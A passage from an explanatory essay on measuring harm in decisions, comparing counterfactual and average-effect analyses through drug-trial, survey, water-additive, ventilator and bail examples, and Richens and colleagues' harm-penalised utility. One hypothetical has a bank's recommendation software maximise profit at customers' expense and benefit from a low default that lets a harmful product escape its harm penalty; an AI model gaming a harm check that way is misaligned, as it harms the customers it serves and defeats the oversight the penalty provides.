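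The paper prints a different formula, which puts the expected harm between max{0, p₁ + p₀ − 1} and min{p₁, p₀}, or between 30% and 50% here. That can't be right, because only 20% of treated patients die. The printed formula gives the limits on the share of patients who would survive either way. For harm as the paper defines it, the correct limits are the ones derived from the four-cell table. The correction doesn't change the paper's broader conclusion that behaviour confines an agent's beliefs about harm to a range.

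Bellot and colleagues also consider agents whose models are only roughly accurate, or whose goals differ somewhat from the outcome the observer measures. Either mismatch makes the observer's conclusions less precise. The researchers hope their results will strengthen the case for designing and studying agents' world models, since observing behaviour alone leaves such questions open.

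## Splitting the average by group

The more researchers record about people, the less one group's gains can cancel another group's losses in the average. Suppose a trial finds that 50% of patients survive a disease with a certain drug and 50% survive without it. Half of the patients carry a gene, and the drug affects carriers and non-carriers differently.

| | Saved by the drug | Killed by the drug | Average effect on survival |
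|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 60% | 20% | +40 points |
| Non-carriers | 20% | 60% | −40 points |
| **Everyone** | **40%** | **40%** | **0** |

The trial reveals only the last column. The average effect across all patients is ½ × 40 − ½ × 40 = 0, so by that measure the drug does no harm. If the researchers separate the two groups, they find that the drug lowers survival among non-carriers by 40 percentage points. Non-carriers are half of the patients, so the drug must kill at least 20% of all patients.

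The true figure is 40%. The rest of the deaths still cancel out with lives saved inside the groups, because the drug kills some patients and saves others among both carriers and non-carriers. Recording another feature might separate more of these patients, and a finer split never lowers the harm the averages reveal. But the cancelling stops completely only when no group contains both people who gain and people who lose.

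Each split also leaves fewer patients in each group, which makes the estimates less precise. Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021), in *Causes of Effects*, call experiments on finely divided groups "fundamentally inadequate" for learning about individuals, because nobody can test both options on the same person. Their criticism holds for groups defined by the features that doctors usually have. But if the features determined each patient's outcome under each option, everyone in a group would have the same individual effect, equal to the group's average.

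### A trial and a survey

In *Personalized Decision Making*, Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl look for the missing information in people's own choices. The hypothetical drug that helps 49% of men and harms 21% comes from this paper, where it treats a deadly disease. A trial randomly assigns men to receive the drug or go without it, and a later survey follows men who chose for themselves whether to take it.

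| | Men | Survivors | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, given the drug | 1,000 | 490 | 49% |
| Trial, not given the drug | 1,000 | 210 | 21% |
| Survey, chose the drug | 1,400 | 980 | 70% |
| Survey, declined the drug | 600 | 420 | 70% |

In the trial, there were 28 fewer deaths per 100 men with the drug. In the survey, 70% of men survived, but only 49% would have survived if all of them had taken the drug. Requiring everyone to take the drug would change the treatment only for men who decline it, so at least 21% of all men must decline the drug and survive, but would die if they took it. The trial results imply that the drug kills at most 21% of men, so it kills exactly 21% and saves 21 + 28 = 49%.

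An analyst who looked only at the average effect would recommend the drug to every man. In a commentary that Sarvet and Stensrud quote, Mueller and Pearl conclude that a counterfactual approach is "vital for effective decision-making policies".

Mueller and Pearl use a simpler case to explain why patients should care. In a trial, 10% of people die in each arm, so either the drug affects nobody's survival, or it saves 10% of people and kills another 10%. Suppose it also relieves pain. In the first case, everyone can take it safely. In the second, people in mild pain may refuse it, while those in unbearable pain may accept the danger for a chance of being saved. Beliefs matter too, since someone whose relative recovered on the drug may expect to be safe. Mueller and Pearl want to tell patients the probabilities of being saved and of being killed by the drug, and let them decide by their own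 values.

A survey could show which account of the drug is right. If everyone who chose for themselves survived, the drug must affect survival, because otherwise 10% would have died whatever they chose. If everyone who took the drug died and everyone who declined it survived, the drug could not save anybody. Choices are informative here because they reflect factors researchers have not recorded, such as how advanced a patient's disease is. Statisticians usually try to remove the influence of such hidden factors, but Mueller and Pearl use it.

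They also say that knowing the drug kills 21% of men gives scientists a reason to look for a marker that identifies those men, so that doctors can withhold the drug from them.

The pain-relief case is weak as a general argument. On either account of the drug, 90% of people survive whether or not they take it, so a patient who cares only about surviving and avoiding pain should take it. Refusing makes sense for someone who minds being killed by a drug more than dying of a disease. Mueller and Pearl think patients are entitled to such preferences, but an analyst who rejects those preferences has no reason to treat the two accounts differently until someone can tell which patients are in danger.

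### The treatment a patient would have chosen

Sarvet and Stensrud reply that the comparison was unfair because the counterfactual analysis used both the trial and the survey, while the interventionist analysis used only the trial. The survey also shows which treatment each man would choose, because surveyed men get the treatment they choose. The trial assigns treatment at random, and researchers rarely record what the men would have chosen. Combining the two datasets can make that choice a relevant feature for any patient whose doctor can find it out.

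The effect in each group follows by subtraction. The survey shows that 70% of choosers survive with the drug and 70% of decliners survive without it. The trial's averages mix the two groups in known proportions, 70% and 30%, so they supply the missing figures. Let s be the decliners' survival rate with the drug:

0.49 = 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × s

The first term on the right is already 0.49, so s = 0. Let u be the choosers' survival rate without the drug:

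0.21 = 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × u

Again the first term accounts for everything, so u = 0.

| | Share of men | Survival without the drug | Survival with the drug | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose the drug | 70% | 0% | 70% | +70 points |
| Would decline the drug | 30% | 70% | 0% | −70 points |
| **All men** | **100%** | **21%** | **49%** | **+28 points** |

Treatment lowers the death rate by 70 percentage points among the 70% of men who would choose it and raises it by 70 points among the 30% who would decline it. The weighted average is a reduction of 0.70 × 70 − 0.30 × 70 = 28 points, as in the trial. The drug does interventionist harm to the men who would decline it, and their 70-point increase, multiplied by their 30% share of all men, gives Mueller and Pearl's 21%.

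This analysis also shows that every man whom the drug would kill is a decliner, because no chooser would survive without it. Doctors would therefore not need the marker that Mueller and Pearl hope to find. If they gave the drug only to men who wanted it, 70% of men would survive, the same as with a perfect marker. The only difference is that they would also withhold it from the 9% of men who would decline it and would die with or without it.

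The same subtraction shows why the drug is safe for women in Mueller and Pearl's example, even though only 27% of the women who choose it survive, compared with 70% of those who decline it. In the trial, 48.9% of women survived with the drug and 21% without it. Since 70% of women choose the drug, these figures imply that none of the choosers would survive without it and all of the decliners would survive with it. The drug therefore raises survival by 27 percentage points among choosers and 30 among decliners.

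Subtraction works for any outcome, including years of life, but only when there are two options. With three, the trial's average for one drug would include two groups who would have chosen something else, and one equation cannot determine two unknown averages.

### When the two analyses agree

Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the agreement seen in this example holds whenever the outcome is yes or no, there are two options, and researchers can properly combine the trial with the survey. Under these conditions, the data imply some counterfactual harm exactly when they imply interventionist harm among those who would choose the treatment or among those who would decline it. A trial proves harm only where an average effect is negative, and this result extends that rule to survey data.

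The reason is visible in the lower limit on the fraction harmed, h, that Jin Tian and Pearl derived in 2000. Let p₁ be the survival rate if everyone takes the drug, p₀ the rate if nobody does, and q the rate when people choose for themselves. Then

h ≥ max{0, q − p₁, p₀ − q, p₀ − p₁}

The term q − p₁ is the decliners' average loss from taking the drug, counted as a share of the whole population. The term p₀ − q is the choosers' loss, counted the same way, and p₀ − p₁ is their sum. The largest of the four numbers is therefore the sum of the positive losses, or zero if neither group loses. For men, the decliners' loss is 0.70 − 0.49 = 0.21 and the choosers' is 0.21 − 0.70 = −0.49, so the limit is 0.21.

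A survey therefore raises the lower limit only if the drug helps one group on average and hurts the other, as Sarvet and Stensrud showed in their original article. If both groups gain, or both lose, their effects don't cancel, and the trial's average already gives the best possible lower limit.

The 21% figure is exact because, in this extreme example, each group is certain to die under one of the options. Suppose instead that 64% of the choosers and 56% of the decliners survived in the survey, with the same trial results as before. Subtraction would give 6% survival for choosers without the drug and 14% for decliners with it, so the drug's effect would be +58 points for choosers and −42 points for decliners. The drug would then kill at least 0.30 × 42 = 12.6% of men and at most 21%. Both analyses would show that the drug kills some men, but not exactly how many.

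The theorem is about what data can prove, so harm may exist even when neither analysis shows it. For example, a survey may not reveal the harm done by Richens and colleagues' treatment 2, which can cause a fatal allergic reaction. If patients' choices are unrelated to both the allergy and their chance of surviving untreated, the effect is +30 points among both choosers and decliners, and neither analysis shows harm.

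The theorem also does not make the two sides choose alike. Suppose a man with the disease in Mueller and Pearl's example arrives unconscious, and nobody knows whether he would have wanted the drug. Two doctors agree that the drug saves 49% of such men and kills 21%. One wants to maximise his chance of survival and gives it. The other counts a death the drug causes as three times as bad as one it prevents, gets 49 − 3 × 21 = −14, and withholds it. Sarvet and Stensrud claim only that the two sides will make equivalent decisions "in uncontroversial settings", and a decision that depends on such a weighting is controversial.

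Mueller and Pearl compare counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which they call indispensable even for studying real quantities. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that mathematicians have often avoided imaginary numbers where they seemed essential, as when François Viète used trigonometry to solve certain cubic equations in the sixteenth century. Their theorem does provide a way to detect harm without counterfactuals, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to give the harm extra weight.

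### What it takes to combine the data

Both analyses subtract figures in one dataset from figures in the other, so they need the same assumptions. Sarvet and Stensrud start from the assumptions that carry a trial's averages over to future patients, and add three about choice:

- Surveyed men get the treatment they want. This fails if some cannot afford the drug or if doctors refuse to prescribe it.
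- Among men with the same recorded features, those in the trial resemble those in the survey in what they would choose, and in how their choices go together with how they would fare under each option.
- Future patients' choices carry the same information about their health. This could fail if men hear about the findings and change their minds about the drug.

Mueller and Pearl's method requires the survey and the trial to describe the same population. They say that it makes no modelling assumptions about the survey and that even a sloppy survey can help, and they are right that choosers and decliners need not be alike. But they concede in a footnote that clinical experts rarely assume this kind of equivalence between a survey and a trial. Joining a trial creates fears and expectations that can affect how patients respond, and trials recruit by strict health criteria and require consent. Treatment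 intention makes the problem worse, since a patient who badly wants or fears the drug has a reason to avoid a trial that assigns it at random. Dawid and Senn, who doubt that trial patients resemble other patients, call the approach "dangerously misguided" and say that nobody should use it in practice.

A difference between the trial and survey populations can make a drug appear harmful. Suppose the men in the trial were sicker than those in the survey, so that survival in each arm was 21 points lower than it would have been among the surveyed men. The average effect is still 28 points, but 70% of the surveyed men would survive if all took the drug, and 42% if none did. By subtraction, 70% of the choosers would survive with the drug and 30% without it, while 70% of the decliners would survive either way. The drug helps the choosers on average, makes no average difference to the decliners,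 and may kill nobody. Yet the researchers would see the same numbers as in Mueller and Pearl's example and conclude that the drug kills 21% of men. That figure is the gap between survival in the survey and survival in the trial, and randomisation does not make those two groups comparable.

In a later note, *Personalized Decision Making under Concurrent-Controlled RCT Data* (2023), Mueller and Pearl consider what can be learned about harm if researchers trust only the difference between a trial's arms. Trial reports often give only this difference, presuming that selection and placebo effects distort both arms equally and cancel out. The survey then no longer raises the lower limit on harm, but it still lowers the upper limit. The drug could kill anywhere from 0 to 30% of the men, whereas the average effect alone allows up to 36%. The data therefore no longer prove that the drug harms anyone.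 In other cases, a survey can lower the upper limit more. If half of patients choose a drug, 90% of them recover, only 10% of the others do, and the average effect is zero, then the drug can harm at most 10% of patients.

The data provide a partial check on the assumptions. Surveyed men who took the drug and survived make up 0.70 × 0.70 = 49% of the total, and they would also survive if everyone took it, so survival in the trial's drug arm should be at least 49%. The example only just passes. If 48% had survived in that arm, the decliners' survival rate with the drug would have to be about −3%, which is impossible. In small samples such a result could be due to chance, but in large studies it would show that an assumption was false. Passing the check does not show that the assumptions are true, since the example with sicker trial patients produces the same data.

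Researchers can avoid the subtraction by asking people which treatment they would choose before randomly assigning one. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) extends a design of this kind, which Andrew Forney and Elias Bareinboim suggested in 2019, to treatments involving a series of decisions. At each stage, researchers record what the patient would naturally have received. They can then compare treated and untreated people with the same intention, as they would compare people of the same age or sex, and find the best rule for using that intention in later decisions. People may not do what they say they would, and those with strong preferences may still refuse to join. But both survival rates for each group come from the same randomised trial, so researchers won't mistake a difference in recruitment between two studies for harm.

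## Why penalising a fall in expected utility leaves an agent's choice unchanged

Better data can reveal harm that an average hides, but someone still has to decide how much that harm should count. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the expected harm from an action's expected utility. They count harm person by person, and λ, the harm weight, sets how much extra a unit of harm counts against a unit of benefit. A trial usually can't supply that harm figure, but it can supply the expected-utility contrast needed for interventionist harm, which is the fall in expected utility below the default. If the formula subtracts λ times this fall instead, it uses only averages, but an agent with this penalty usually makes the same choice as an agent without it.

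### Three penalties that change nothing

Suppose an agent wants to maximise a patient's expected utility, and the default d is one of the actions it can take. The simplest penalty uses the whole contrast, so that a rise above the default earns a bonus and a fall below it incurs a charge. The score of action a is then

E[U | a] − λ(E[U | d] − E[U | a]) = (1 + λ)E[U | a] − λE[U | d]

The last term is the same for every action, so the penalty multiplies each action's expected utility by 1 + λ and subtracts a constant. This cannot change which action ranks highest, as long as λ is not negative. The default appears only in the constant, so two people who disagree about it will still choose the same action.

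One might object that the bonus for rises spoils the penalty. Without the bonus, the score is

E[U | a] − λ max(0, E[U | d] − E[U | a])

Above the default, the score equals expected utility. Below it, the score falls by 1 + λ for each unit of expected utility lost. The score therefore always rises with expected utility, so the ranking of actions stays the same. A penalty that grew with the square of the fall, or a fixed penalty for any fall, would also leave the ranking unchanged, for the same reason.

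A stricter rule forbids every action with lower expected utility than the default. It never forbids the best action, because the default is one of the options and the best option cannot be worse than it. The rule therefore removes only actions the agent would have rejected anyway.

Only this last argument depends on the default being available. Suppose the default is standard care, which would save 60% of patients, but a remote clinic has only two other drugs, which save 50% and 55%. The ban would leave the clinic with nothing to prescribe, whereas either penalty would still rank the 55% drug first.

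The table works through Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis example, using the scale on which they value a latent infection at 5 out of 10. It multiplies the expected utilities by six to avoid fractions. Weak antibiotics are the default. Compared with them, no treatment lowers expected utility in the table by 5, and strong antibiotics raise it by 6.

| Score | No treatment | Weak antibiotics | Strong antibiotics |
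|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (λ = 0) | 25 | 30 | 36 |
| Bonus and charge, λ = 1 | 20 | 30 | 42 |
| Bonus and charge, λ = 10 | −25 | 30 | 96 |
| Charge only, λ = 1 | 20 | 30 | 36 |
| Charge only, λ = 10 | −25 | 30 | 36 |
| Ban on falls | forbidden | 30 | 36 |

Strong antibiotics score highest in every row. If they were the default instead, expected utility would fall by 11 with no treatment and by 6 with weak antibiotics. With λ = 1, no treatment would score 14, weak antibiotics 24 and strong antibiotics 36, so the ranking would stay the same.

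Rankings by interventionist harm also never form a cycle once the utility scale is fixed, because they are equivalent to rankings by expected utility. Sarvet and Stensrud come close to building this equivalence into their definition. They describe interventionist harm as taking a treatment that fails to maximise expected utility given the patient's relevant features, so a doctor who maximises expected utility cannot do harm in that sense.

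An agent that cared only about avoiding falls in expected utility would behave differently. In the table, it would be indifferent between weak and strong antibiotics, because neither has lower expected utility than the default. It could always avoid a fall by taking the default, however much better the alternatives were.

The result depends on measuring harm by averages. Richens and colleagues instead penalise harm measured person by person. Their treatments 1 and 2 have the same expected utility but different amounts of this harm, so their penalty favours the less harmful treatment at any positive λ.

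Unequal weights can also leave a choice unchanged when people apply them to averages. Koch and colleagues discuss a proposal by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil in which a player must choose between two guns in Russian roulette. The player survives with probability 5/6 with the first gun and 6/7 with the second. The first gun scores 1 if it gives the better chance of survival, while the second scores only 0.5 if it does. The second gives the better chance, so it scores 0.5 and the first scores 0, and the player takes the second gun, as with equal weights. Koch and colleagues prove that with two options, under mild conditions, any scheme that replaces outcomes with survival chances makes the same recommendation as some scheme that ignores the option not taken.

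There is also more than one way to replace outcomes with probabilities. One alternative formula multiplies the two guns' probabilities together and favours the first gun. But this assumes that the player's outcomes with the two guns are independent, which cannot be established from the averages alone.

### When the penalty does change the choice

The proof compares every action with a single default expected utility and assumes that the agent wants to maximise the same utility that the penalty protects. If patients differ in known ways and the doctor can choose separately for each kind of patient, the proof applies to each kind and the penalty still doesn't change the choice. The penalty matters when something prevents separate choices, or when the agent wants to maximise something other than that utility.

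Suppose a city must put the same additive in everyone's water. Half of its people are adults and half are children. Additive A raises the expected utility of adults by 10 and lowers that of children by 4, while additive B raises both by 2. A has the higher average effect, 3 against 2. If the city charges λ for falls in each group separately, A's score is

½ × 10 − ½ × 4 − λ × ½ × 4 = 3 − 2λ

B lowers nobody's expected utility, so its score stays at 2. The city should switch to B once λ exceeds 0.5. Banning any fall in either group's expected utility would have the same effect.

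The switch requires a penalty for falls without a matching bonus for rises. If rises earned a bonus at the same rate, the scores would be 3(1 + λ) and 2(1 + λ), and A would always score higher. The switch also requires scoring the groups separately. An analyst who looked only at the city's overall average would see a rise of 3 with A and nothing to penalise. And if the city could give adults A and children B, it would do so at any λ, because the average gain would be 6 and neither group would see a fall.

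The choice now also depends on the default. If additive B were already in the water, A would change the two groups' expected utility by +8 and −6. A's score relative to B would be 1 − 3λ, so the city should keep B once λ exceeds one third instead of one half.

A limited supply can link groups even when people don't all have to receive the same thing. Imagine ten ventilators, five at a northern hospital and five at a southern one. Each saves 0.8 lives a month in the north, where patients are sicker, and 0.4 in the south. Moving the southern five north would save four more lives a month there and cost two in the south. Without a penalty, the health service should move them. If it penalises falls at each hospital and the present arrangement is the default, the score of the move is

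4 − 2 − 2λ = 2 − 2λ

With λ above 1, the ventilators stay where they are. But if the default is that neither hospital has any ventilators, sending all ten north lowers nobody's prospects, so the service should do so at any λ. A heavy penalty therefore tends to preserve whatever arrangement people call the default, and the southern patients' claim to their ventilators depends on which arrangement that is.

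The penalty also matters when an agent pursues its own goal. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may have any objective and may not know what the user wants. Suppose a bank's software chooses which of three savings products to recommend. It maximises the bank's profit minus a penalty for lowering customers' expected utility below what it would be without a recommendation.

| Product | Profit | Change in customers' expected utility | Score, charge only | Score, bonus and charge |
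|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −4 | 10 − 4λ | 10 − 4λ |
| B | 6 | +1 | 6 | 6 + λ |
| C | 5 | +8 | 5 | 5 + 8λ |

With no penalty, the software recommends A. If it is penalised only for falls in customers' expected utility, it switches to B when λ exceeds 1 and never recommends C, which is slightly less profitable than B but much better for customers. If it is also rewarded for rises, it switches from A to C when λ passes about 0.42. Here the penalty alone keeps the bank from hurting its customers on average, and adding the reward gives it a reason to serve them.

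This is the most useful of the exceptions, because a penalty on interventionist harm restrains the agent and an experiment can measure that harm. But the bank would have a reason to argue for a low default. If it could use as the default a product that left customers 4 units worse off than they are now, A would no longer count as harmful, and the software would recommend it at any λ under the charge-only rule. The penalty would also permit a product that ruined a few customers if the others gained enough to bring the average up.

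### Gain equality

Anyone who objects to that last product will want to weight each customer's outcome before averaging. We can still compute some of these weighted averages from a trial. For a treatment and a yes-or-no outcome such as survival, patients fall into four *response types*: those the treatment saves, those it harms, those who survive either way and those who die either way. In *Unit Selection*, Li and Pearl (2022) let the decision-maker set a payoff for treating a patient of each type, with the aim of treating groups that have a high expected payoff.

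As the four-cell table in an earlier section showed, a trial leaves only one number free, the fraction harmed, h. If h rises by one percentage point while both survival rates stay the same, the share saved also rises by one point, and the shares who survive either way and die either way each fall by one. The expected payoff stays the same only if

payoff for saved + payoff for harmed = payoff for surviving either way + payoff for dying either way

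Li and Pearl call this condition *gain equality*. When it holds, h cancels and the two survival rates are enough to calculate the expected payoff. Otherwise, the expected payoff depends on h, and a trial can usually only give a range for it.

The table applies the condition to four sets of payoffs, with p₁ for survival with treatment and p₀ for survival without it.

| | Saved | Harmed | Survives either way | Dies either way | Expected payoff |
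|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and benefit count equally | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | p₁ − p₀ |
| Harm counts double | +1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | p₁ − p₀ − h |
| Treatment has a cost c | 1 − c | −1 − c | −c | −c | p₁ − p₀ − c |
| Untreated survival counts double | +1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | p₁ − 2p₀ |

A score of +1 for a life saved and −1 for a death caused satisfies gain equality, since 1 − 1 = 0 + 0, and its average equals the average treatment effect. A score of +1 and −2 does not satisfy it, since 1 − 2 is not 0. Richens and colleagues' two treatments both raise survival from 50% to 80%, but this second score averages 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 2. A trial of either treatment could establish only that the average lies between 0.1 and 0.3.

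An analyst who wants to count harm twice but has only the averages might double the weight on untreated survival, as in the last row. This formula subtracts 2 for each patient harmed, but it also subtracts 1 for each patient who would survive either way. Both of Richens and colleagues' treatments then score 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so the analyst would reject the harmless treatment along with the harmful one. Li and Pearl show that every weighted difference between two rates implicitly assigns payoffs of this sort.

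In one of their examples, a car manufacturer makes $50,000 on each hybrid and can offer an incentive that costs $5,000 per car sold. The offer earns $45,000 from a customer who buys because of it, loses $5,000 on one who would have bought anyway, makes no difference with one who would never buy, and loses $50,000 on one who decides not to buy because of it. These payoffs satisfy gain equality, because 45,000 − 50,000 = −5,000 + 0, so the manufacturer can learn from an ordinary experiment which groups of customers to target. Suppose, however, that people who would have paid full price learn from the discount to wait for the next one, at a further cost to the manufacturer of $2,000 each. The two sides of the equation become −5,000 and −7,000, and an experiment no longer determines the expected profit, even though nobody in the example cares about harm as such.

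Li and Pearl's vaccine example is less convincing. They score +1 for each person the vaccine protects and −1 for everyone else, including those for whom it makes no difference. In a hypothetical group, 60% of people escape infection with the vaccine and 30% without it. The vaccine protects 35% and causes infection in 5%, so the true score is 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30. Li and Pearl use the midpoint of the range the data allow, −0.1, and advise against offering the vaccine, whereas a comparison of averages favours it. They count this as a failure of the averages. But their payoffs treat a wasted dose as no better than an infection caused by the vaccine, so they would withhold a vaccine that cuts infections from 70% to 40%. A health service worried about wasted doses could instead subtract a fixed amount for every dose, which satisfies gain equality.

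Payoffs need not satisfy gain equality under monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment harms nobody. The two survival rates then determine the share of every type, so a trial provides enough information to calculate the expected payoff.

### Which utilities averages can support

Gain equality covers two options and two outcomes. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, find the general condition for any finite number of options and outcomes. They consider counterfactual utilities, which may depend on all of a person's potential outcomes, and write them as losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed. The condition determines when data can establish the difference in expected utility between any two policies, in any population.

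The data may come from a trial, or from records of ordinary care that meet the conditions of comparability and positivity described earlier. Under those conditions, Koch and Imai prove that the differences are identified if and only if the utility is *additive*, meaning that it has the form

U(a; y₀, y₁, …) = f₀(a, y₀) + f₁(a, y₁) + … + g(y₀, y₁, …)

Each f depends on only one potential outcome and the action taken. The term g may depend on all the potential outcomes jointly, but not on the action.

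An additive utility is enough to compare policies because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Each f depends only on the outcomes under one option, which the data provide. Nobody can estimate the average of g, but it is the same for every policy, so it cancels when two policies are compared.

The other half of the proof uses pairs of populations that have the same distribution of outcomes under each option but match those outcomes differently within individuals. No data could distinguish two such populations, so any difference that can be identified from data must be the same in both. Koch and Imai show that this can hold for every such pair only if the utility is additive.

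The term g matters when, for example, a doctor assigns a utility of 1 to a patient who survives and 0 to one who dies, but subtracts 5 for anyone who would die whether treated or not. The total utility then depends on how many such patients there are, which a trial does not reveal. The doctor's choice doesn't depend on that number, because the 5 is lost either way. Gain equality can therefore fail for the payoffs of treating but still hold for the gain from treating over not treating. Sarvet and Stensrud state the condition in terms of that gain, which is what a decision requires.

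Koch and Imai also offer a test of whether someone's values satisfy gain equality. In one population, half would survive with or without treatment and half would die either way. In a second, treatment saves half and kills the other half. In both populations, half survive whether everyone is treated or no one is. Someone whose values satisfy gain equality must therefore make the same recommendation for both. If someone would treat the first population (to relieve pain, say) but not the second, no trial can fully inform decisions based on their values.

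Koch and colleagues state the same limitation as an axiom. A decision-maker with an additive utility may care what would have happened under other options, but not how one person's potential outcomes are jointly distributed. Critics of the average effect care about exactly this joint distribution, so the theorem is of little use to them unless they give up part of their complaint.

With two options, an additive utility doesn't even extend the range of possible choices. Suppose a doctor gives 1 for survival and subtracts r, for regret, whenever the patient would have survived under the other option. Treating then scores p₁ − r p₀ and not treating scores p₀ − r p₁. The difference is

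(p₁ − r p₀) − (p₀ − r p₁) = (1 + r)(p₁ − p₀)

The regret becomes a multiplier, as the harm weight did earlier. Koch and Imai prove that for any additive utility with two options, there is a utility that depends only on outcomes and ranks all policies the same way.

That outcome-only utility may differ from the doctor's original utility. Suppose treatment raises survival by 0.3 but causes discomfort that lowers utility by 0.35. Without regret, the doctor should not treat, since 0.3 − 0.35 is negative. With regret about survival at r = 0.5, the difference becomes 1.5 × 0.3 − 0.35 = +0.10, and the doctor should treat, just as if survival had been valued at 1.5 from the start. A penalty on the fall in expected utility, which includes discomfort, would instead scale the whole difference, leaving it negative, so the doctor still should not treat.

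The equivalence also holds only within one population. For example, there might be two towns where nobody receives a treatment and everyone dies, but in one of them the treatment would have saved everyone. Koch and colleagues note that an outcome-only utility must rate the two towns equally, while an additive utility can rate them differently. This difference could matter to a funder deciding which town to help, but it cannot change whom a doctor treats within a town.

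### Three or more options

With three or more options, an additive utility can lead to choices that no outcome-only utility would reproduce in every population, but not every form of regret does this. If a doctor subtracts the same penalty r for each unchosen drug on which the patient would have survived, drug a's score is its own survival rate minus r times the sum of the other drugs' rates. This equals (1 + r) times its own rate minus r times the total for all the drugs, so the drug with the highest survival rate still scores highest. The choice can change only if the weight on an unchosen option's outcome depends on which option the doctor chose.

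In Koch and Imai's example, a judge can release a defendant, release them under supervision or detain them until trial. In their invented population, 40% of defendants would commit no crime if simply released, 45% would commit none under supervision, and detention prevents all crime. Avoiding a crime adds 1 to the judge's utility, supervision subtracts 0.03 and detention subtracts 0.3. The judge also regrets needless severity, so detention subtracts a further r for each milder option under which the defendant would have committed no crime, and supervision subtracts a further r/10 if simple release would have been enough.

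| | Release | Supervision | Detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regret (r = 0) | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| r = 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.404 | 0.36 |
| r = 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.15 |

For instance, detention with r = 0.4 scores 1 − 0.3 − 0.4 × (0.40 + 0.45) = 0.36. As regret grows, the best choice changes from detention to supervision and then to release. All the figures come from the three averages, so the judge doesn't need to know how any one defendant would behave under each option.

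A judge without regret could reach the same decisions for this population by assigning detention a lower utility, but that would not work for every population. If r stays at 0.4 but only 30% of defendants, instead of 45%, would commit no crime under supervision, detention scores 0.70 − 0.4 × (0.40 + 0.30) = 0.42 and beats release, which still scores 0.40. The results of detention and release haven't changed, so a utility based only on outcomes would still rank them as before. It seems reasonable that detention should be harder to justify when a milder measure would often work, although some people will dislike a rule that lets the ranking of two options depend on a third.

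Koch and Imai's judge might also want to subtract extra utility for each crime that follows release and that supervision would have prevented. This deduction depends on two potential outcomes of the same defendant, so it is not additive. If supervision never provoked a crime that simple release would have avoided, the deduction would apply to 45 − 40 = 5% of released defendants. In the invented population it applies to 25%, because supervision prevents crimes by some defendants and provokes crimes by others. The averages alone are consistent with any share from 5% to 45%.

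## Cautious objectives that look only at outcomes

Designers can make an agent cautious even if it knows nothing about how each person's outcome under one action relates to their outcome under another. Investors do something similar when they accept a lower average return for less variation. But the usual methods guard against bad outcomes, which are not always worse than what would have happened otherwise. For example, a patient who dies after treatment might also have died without it.

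### Bad outcomes and losses

Suppose 1,000 people would each live 100 weeks without a drug. With the drug, 990 of them would live 101 weeks and the other ten would live only 10. The drug raises the average lifespan by 0.09 weeks, so a doctor who maximises the average would give it. The table compares the average with three more cautious scores.

| Score | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
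| Average weeks | 100 | 100.09 |
| Average square root of weeks | 10 | 9.98 |
| Average weeks minus 0.01 × variance | 100 | 99.27 |
| Average weeks among the worst-off 1% | 100 | 10 |

The square root is a curved utility, so each extra week adds less than the one before, and a few very short lives can outweigh many small gains. The variance penalty subtracts β times the variance, with β = 0.01 here, which lowers the score of any action that spreads outcomes out. The last score, which financial analysts call expected shortfall, protects the worst-off no matter how many other people gain.

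A doctor could also compare the whole distributions and give the drug only if, for every length of life, at least as many people reach it with the drug as without. Statisticians call this condition stochastic dominance. The drug fails it, because all 1,000 people would reach 50 weeks without the drug and only 990 would with it.

All four methods reject the drug, as a critic of averages would want. They succeed because everyone would have lived 100 weeks without the drug, so anyone who lives only 10 weeks with it must have lost 90. Suppose instead that, without the drug, ten people would live 10 weeks and 990 would live 101. With the drug, the numbers are the same, but a different ten people die early, each losing 91 weeks. The two distributions are identical, so no score calculated from them can distinguish this drug from one that does nothing.

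Cautious scores can also reject a treatment that harms nobody. For the six patients in the first table, the lifespans from shortest to longest are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 years without treatment and 1, 3, 5, 5, 6 and 7 with it. Treatment dominates, although it shortens Edith's and Frank's lives by two years each. It also raises the variance from 2.9 to 3.9, so a doctor who subtracts more than one times the variance from the mean lifespan withholds it. The doctor would also withhold it in the second population, where each column contains the same lifespans as before but the treatment lengthens three lives and shortens none.

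The variance that matters for harm is the variance of the individual effects, meaning the differences between each person's two outcomes. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an action can be better on average and still harm many people if these effects vary widely. Their variance is 5.3 in the first population of six and 1.3 in the second, but a trial cannot distinguish the two populations.

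When patients either survive or die, the survival rate determines the whole distribution of outcomes. Richens and colleagues' treatments 1 and 2 both have 80% survival, so they get the same score on any measure that depends only on that distribution.

### An extra charge for one treatment

A designer can separate the two treatments by letting the score depend on the action as well as the outcome. Suppose survival scores 1, death after treatment 1 scores 0, and death after treatment 2 scores −c. Treatment 1 then averages 0.8 and treatment 2 averages 0.8 − 0.2c, so the agent prefers treatment 1 for any positive c. Richens and colleagues point out that such a penalty could come from human feedback. If clinicians give worse ratings to deaths after treatment 2, an agent that learns from their ratings will avoid treatment 2.

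The penalty works only because someone already knew which treatment was harmful. It is also imprecise, since it applies to all 20 deaths per 100 patients on treatment 2, although 10 of those 20 patients would have died without treatment.

Now suppose the manufacturers change both formulas, so that treatment 1 causes the fatal allergy and treatment 2 works as treatment 1 used to. Both still have 80% survival, so an agent that retrains on the new outcomes applies the same penalty to treatment 2 and continues to prescribe treatment 1. Of every 100 patients it treats, it now kills ten who would have survived untreated. Someone could move the penalty to treatment 1, but only after learning of the change from something other than survival rates.

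### Harm-penalised utility

Richens and colleagues build the comparison with the default into the score itself. Suppose a person with features x receives action a and has outcome y. The harm is the expected amount by which the default would have been better for that person, given what happened:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(d) = y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(d, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here y* ranges over the outcomes the person might have had under the default d. The *harm-penalised utility* is

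V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ · h(a, x, y)
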